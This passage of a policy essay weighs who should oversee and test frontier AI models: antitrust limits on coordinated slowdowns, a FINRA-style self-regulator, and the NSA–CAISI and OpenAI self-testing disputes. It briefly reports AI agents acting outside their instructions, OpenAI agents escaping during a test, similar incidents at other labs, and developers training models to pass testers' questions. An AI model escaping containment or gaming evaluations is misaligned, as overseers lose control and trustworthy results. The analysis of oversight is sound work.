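American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so developers that jointly delayed a dangerous model might break it, even if they acted for safety. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both safety rules and an antitrust shield, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported.

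Ferguson's suspicion has some historical support. The Nasdaq dealers kept their prices high inside a self-regulating market. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason courts should not accept less competition in exchange for safety.

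Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Most thought that ordinary law could allow narrow safety agreements, with help from official guidance such as a Justice Department letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber did not report how many experts took part, so the exercise is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a poll. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

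The antitrust risk depends on what the self-regulatory organization would do. Existing law probably allows developers to share test methods or agree on a minimum standard. An agreement to delay releases, such as the slowdown Hassabis wants his proposed body to coordinate, is much riskier. Thomas proposes that Congress explicitly protect safety agreements. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements among companies and shield them from antitrust claims.

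### Can a private body hold this much power?

Zac Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Under the Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal power must be appointed through a process such as presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's officials enforce federal law without such an appointment. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, made this argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC* in 2026, so he is writing as an advocate in an ongoing dispute.

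Courts have so far limited FINRA's power but not abolished it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Hoefer concludes that an AI SRO would be lawful if the government made the final decisions on rules and serious penalties. However, this would delay expulsion, the most important penalty, and a developer could keep selling its model during the review.

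According to the Cato Institute article, a loosely supervised SRO may use public power without answering to anyone, while tight government supervision brings back, through approvals and appeals, the delays that the industry wanted to avoid. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Thomas values an SRO partly because its board would be outside presidents' control, but Morgan objects to FINRA because presidents lack that control over it.

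The Cato article proposes splitting the work to avoid creating a single powerful body. Several private evaluators would specialise in subjects such as cyber or biology, each under the agency that already handles that subject, while CAISI would set common thresholds and a minimum standard of testing. Only government could block a model or punish a developer. However, the split would give the agencies that fought over testing in May separate areas of authority to defend. A developer might also choose the most lenient evaluator, much as Countrywide moved to the thrift office, although the common minimum standard would limit the gain.

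Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the advantages of an SRO, including industry funding and high salaries, but says it has never done so. The board that replaced the auditors' peer reviews comes close to a counterexample. Levies on companies and brokers fund it, its staff are outside the civil service pay scale, and accountants do not run it. The SEC appoints its members, which largely meets Morgan's objection. The Supreme Court left the board standing in 2010 but removed its members' special protection from dismissal. An AI version, with no developers on its board, could charge developers for testers at the $1 million salaries Thomas expects them to command. A hundred testers would cost $100 million a year, ten times what Congress gives CAISSI.

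## How can a claim to competence be told from a claim to turf?

An institution that wants an oversight function will usually say that it is the most competent to perform it. The claim is easy to make, so an agency with excellent testers and an agency that only wants the role can use the same words. An agency that wants the turf may also be the best at the work.

Actions are better evidence than words when they would be easy for a competent institution and unattractive to one that mainly wants the role. The theories of Wilson, Carpenter and Hood suggest five tests:

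- The blame test asks whether the claimant accepts the costly parts of the work as well as the prestigious ones. An institution seeking credit will want early access to a new model, but it may not want to answer for a danger it missed.
- The resources test asks whether it requests staff and money or only authority. An institution that intends to do the work needs people to do it.
- The consistency test asks whether its argument changes with its rival. "We employ the most virologists" is equally relevant against every competitor.
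- The use test asks whether it has used the powers it already has.
- The results test asks whether data on its performance support the claim.

Nobody has checked how often these tests give the right answer. Only the results test measures competence directly, and a determined claimant could pass some of the others. For example, the budget-maximising official in Niskanen's theory would always pass the resources test.

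The table applies the tests to the dispute between the NSA and CAISI over testing models, and to OpenAI's claim to test its own. "Supported" means the evidence fits a claim to competence, and "contradicted" means it counts against one.

| Test | NSA | CAISI | OpenAI, testing its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Unknown | Unknown | Supported |
| Resources | Unknown | Supported | Unknown |
| Consistency | Supported, for cyber only | Contradicted, mildly | Contradicted |
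| Use | Unknown | Supported | Supported |
| Results | Unknown | Unknown | Contradicted |

### The NSA and CAISI

Executive Order 14409 rules out licensing, so neither agency has had the chance to accept or refuse the power to approve models. The NSA does decide which models count as covered frontier models, and developers cannot opt out of that decision (Breaking Defense, 2026). But the agency uses a classified benchmark and need not always tell the developer the result, so few people would notice a mistake. In December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) compared the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the NSA has taken on an unpopular job without having to defend it in public.

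Both agencies did accept one smaller risk, that they may later have to explain why they did nothing about a warning. On 16 October CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. Under these practices, developers should report such incidents and near misses to both CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But reporting is voluntary, and neither agency has shown what it does with the reports.

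The centre passes the resources test because its parent body, NIST, had to apply for the $10 million federal loan that supplements its budget. The centre also needs the money, since it has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies, according to Jessica Ji of Georgetown University (quoted in Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The NSA's budget is classified. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, publicly asked for access to models, but an agency with so many cyber specialists may not need to ask for testers.

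CAISI's supporters have argued differently against different rivals. In May its director, Chris Fall, stressed the "independent" science that the centre could offer, which is an advantage over companies that test themselves. Commerce officials, arguing against the intelligence agencies, said that companies would stop cooperating with spies. A good tester needs both independence and cooperation, but the two conflict when a developer dislikes a result. The contradiction is mild, because the rivals do have different weaknesses.

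The NSA has said little in public to support its own case. When Nextgov/FCW sought comment in May for *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026), a spokesperson referred the reporter to the White House. The NSA's supporters cite its classified knowledge of cyberattacks, an argument that favors it equally over CAISI, a private contractor or a developer. That knowledge gives the NSA no special claim to test models for biological risks.

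CAISI had used its powers. By its own count, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that it could look for security risks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos in April, although the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The agency's record as a tester is less visible. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, did not say which companies were taking part in the new testing programme. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) explained that the agency also wants access to help it acquire the best commercial AI faster. A request for more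 models therefore does not show that the NSA plans to test them.

Neither agency has published data that would settle the results test. The centre has done forty evaluations, but that number doesn't show how many dangers it found or missed. Officials then told the centre to stop publishing its findings, a decision Senator Ted Budd questioned in a June letter (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The NSA's benchmark is secret, and Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained on X that developers can't "see or contest" it.

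The agencies could produce the missing data without revealing secrets to the public. Each would test the same model separately, and an official with a security clearance would compare their lists. Suppose CAISSI finds 20 flaws, the NSA finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The NSA found half of the flaws CAISSI found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. On that estimate, CAISSI found about two-thirds of the flaws, and both agencies missed about five.

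Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, and software engineers have used the method for code reviews. The method assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is equally hard to find. If both agencies tend to find the same easy flaws, the true total is higher than the estimate.

The missing evidence leaves the NSA's claim unproven but does not refute it. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for the agency's staffing plans and test results in private and judge the claim by the same criteria.

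### OpenAI and its own models

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives developers "primary responsibility" for evaluating their systems because they know the systems best and control how they build them.

OpenAI provides the most evidence for judging such a claim. It keeps the decision to release its models, which exposes it to blame but also protects its income. Its response to the Hugging Face attack is more informative. Gold reported in August that the company would halt training for several weeks to make internal changes, which is a major sacrifice for a developer competing with other labs.

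OpenAI has the staff and computing power to test thoroughly, but outsiders don't know how much of either it uses for safety tests. The eight state attorneys general who sued it in October accuse it of rushing those tests.

The consistency test counts against OpenAI. Its June blueprint asked Congress to strengthen CAISI, so the company accepts that outsiders can evaluate its models well. But it would never let CAISI block a release, however skilled CAISI became, so a lack of government skill cannot be its whole objection. Microsoft's position is easier to reconcile with a concern for competence, because it tests its own models and told Gold that CAISI adds scientific and national security expertise.

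OpenAI passes the use test because it has evaluated its own models for years, but its results are less reassuring. Its agents escaped during a test in July, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, and the UK AISI found weaknesses that OpenAI listed in its own safety document for GPT-5.6. These failures show that a developer needs outside testers, but they leave open whether outsiders would do better alone, because nobody has compared the two on the same model under equal conditions.

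Some of a developer's advantage comes from keeping information to itself. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that frontier companies hold and protect the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. A company could share these with an outside tester, but its engineers' experience of building the model is much harder to transfer.

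A developer that sees an outside tester's questions can train its model to answer them, so *Position* (2025) argues that good outside evaluation must protect the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's model. It suggests cryptography and secure hardware as possible ways to do both. A developer that writes its own tests can keep them from the team that trains the model, but outsiders must trust it to do so.

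### Assigning a function when motives are unclear

Legislators may have to assign a function before anyone has established why an institution wants it. They can instead ask what the task requires and which kind of institution can meet those requirements.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, originally called *Public vs Private Bodies*, based their answer on nine auditing systems. These include the certification of aircraft and medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and the auditing of companies' accounts. They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then asked three questions:

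1. How critical is the audit? It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is great, the risks are uncertain, checking a company's claims is expensive, or the information is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them? If there are many audits and little secret information, private auditors may be better.
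3. Which available auditor has the qualities that the first two answers call for?

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could review companies' governance and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. By their own rough estimate, the public body would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, whereas CAISI had about 30.

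The evidence behind the three questions is limited. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were more involved in auditing critical industries, but did not measure whether those audits worked better. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees certified much of the 737 MAX.

The study scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as uncertainty and market concentration. Company accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86. At the low end, AI would be only slightly above finance, where private auditors do much of the work. At the high end, it would score higher than every other industry in the study. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore use the same method to reach opposite conclusions about who should test it.

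*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists eight criteria for deciding who should write a test, though its summary gives the number as nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise needed, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the test's author has a strong reason to prevent the harm. The others concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily a public body could check that the test works. The paper recommends that governments first identify who is able to write the test, then choose among them by speed and independence. An institution with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could detect a bad test quickly.

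### One biological evaluation

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen using information that is already public. One method is a human uplift study. Researchers give two similar groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task that requires some of the skills needed to make a pathogen. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use the model. If 10 of 50 volunteers succeed without the model and 20 of 50 with it, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 40%.

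This kind of study requires scarce biological expertise but no classified information and little access to the model's inner workings, so a university or a non-profit could design it. Because the potential harm is great and the risks are highly uncertain, Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies fund several outside groups to develop such studies, and perhaps also require developers to produce evaluations that others can check.

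The questions in Stein and colleagues' paper lead to a similar answer about who should run the study. Stein and colleagues would allow developer-selected auditors only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard. The risks here are too uncertain to meet that condition, so a public body should run the study or appoint someone to run it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a small agency could commission a study for each major model. Under the two papers' combined approach, outside biologists would design the study, a government-appointed evaluator would run it, and CAISSI would judge the results.

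If a test uses classified data on real weapons and requires close examination of the model's internals, Thurnherr and colleagues would instead have government specialists develop it themselves. This suggests dividing the work between the American agencies, with classified cyber tests going to the NSA and unclassified biology tests to CAISSI. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination*, similarly advise policymakers to allocate authority separately for each function.

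CAISSI's first benchmark with Scale AI is an example of joint development. The chemistry test has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. CAISSI gained chemists and a test that developers had not seen, but Scale is not fully independent, because Meta bought almost half of it in 2025.

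The people who write the criteria also have interests. Thurnherr's co-authors include staff of the UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which develops biological evaluations and could receive the funding that the paper recommends. Their reasoning about the uplift study is still sound, and the paper notes that its authors do not all agree with every point, but a government should also consult groups that do not sell evaluations.

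### Tools that weaken the pull of turf

Governments can also make a function less attractive to institutions that want it for the wrong reasons. The measure with the best evidence is having one institution pay an auditor and another choose it. In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, which was part of a set of changes that made auditors' reports far more accurate.

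Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies act as brokers, negotiating access to models on evaluators' behalf and learning what their contracts say. Nobody has tested this for AI. Brokering would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers but could increase their dependence on the broker. If CAISSI were the broker and the White House directed its work, an evaluator might avoid findings that would embarrass the White House.

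When several agencies share a subject, the law can require them to work together. Freeman and Rossi, two law professors, argue that overlap is too common for merging agencies to remove it. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average American law gives authority to almost three agencies. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes several degrees of cooperation, the weakest of which is optional consultation. A law can also require an agency to consult another, to respond publicly to its advice, or to follow that advice unless it has a good reason not to. The strongest requirement is to get the other agency's consent.

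Under the June order, the agencies that build the testing process must consult the commerce secretary but need not follow his advice. If the NSA had to give a written reason whenever it rejected CAISSI's view of a model, overseers with security clearances could later see which agency had been right more often. Giving CAISSI a veto would protect its role better, but a disagreement could then leave a dangerous model without any decision.

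Agencies can also write rules together. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend mostly on how much fuel it burns, so the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates pollution, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets fuel economy standards, were in effect regulating the same engines. In 2010 they issued matching standards for cars from 2012 to 2016, which spared manufacturers two conflicting sets of requirements. In 2020 the same agencies jointly weakened the standards for later cars, so joint rules can settle a conflict between agencies without being stricter.

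As a White House adviser, Freeman worked on some of the initiatives in the article. She and Rossi judge the tools mainly by what they could achieve, and do not measure whether the tools reduced disputes over turf. October's incident practices show that CAISSI and the NSA can cooperate, but the document is voluntary and took no decisions away from either.

Coordination can also make blame harder to assign. Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring it may blur who is accountable to the president. If CAISI and the NSA both had to sign a decision, each could blame the other for a mistake. Naming a lead agency reduces this problem because one institution collects the others' advice and answers for the decision. American environmental law uses a lead agency for projects that need several agencies' approval. There is little evidence that this reduces fights over turf,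 and agencies may fight harder to become the lead.

A legislature can assign a function for a fixed period, so that the holder must justify keeping it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a similar limit on subsidies for outside evaluators. They think the subsidies could help for two to four years but should not become permanent.

The American law under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA expires every five years. Congress used the 1997 renewal to shorten the agency's review deadline. But the agency negotiates with the industry before each renewal, so the expiry date also gives companies a regular chance to change the terms.

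Colorado began reviewing its agencies under such "sunset" laws in 1976, and dozens of states copied it, though several later abandoned the practice. States have closed or merged some agencies under these laws, but there is no good evidence that the laws make the remaining agencies less protective of their turf.

A short term could discourage CAISI from training specialists or building secure laboratories, because it might lose the work before either became useful. A five-year renewable term would allow time for both. The renewal decision would be most useful if Congress required the agencies to test some of the same models from the start, so that legislators had a record of what each had found and missed.
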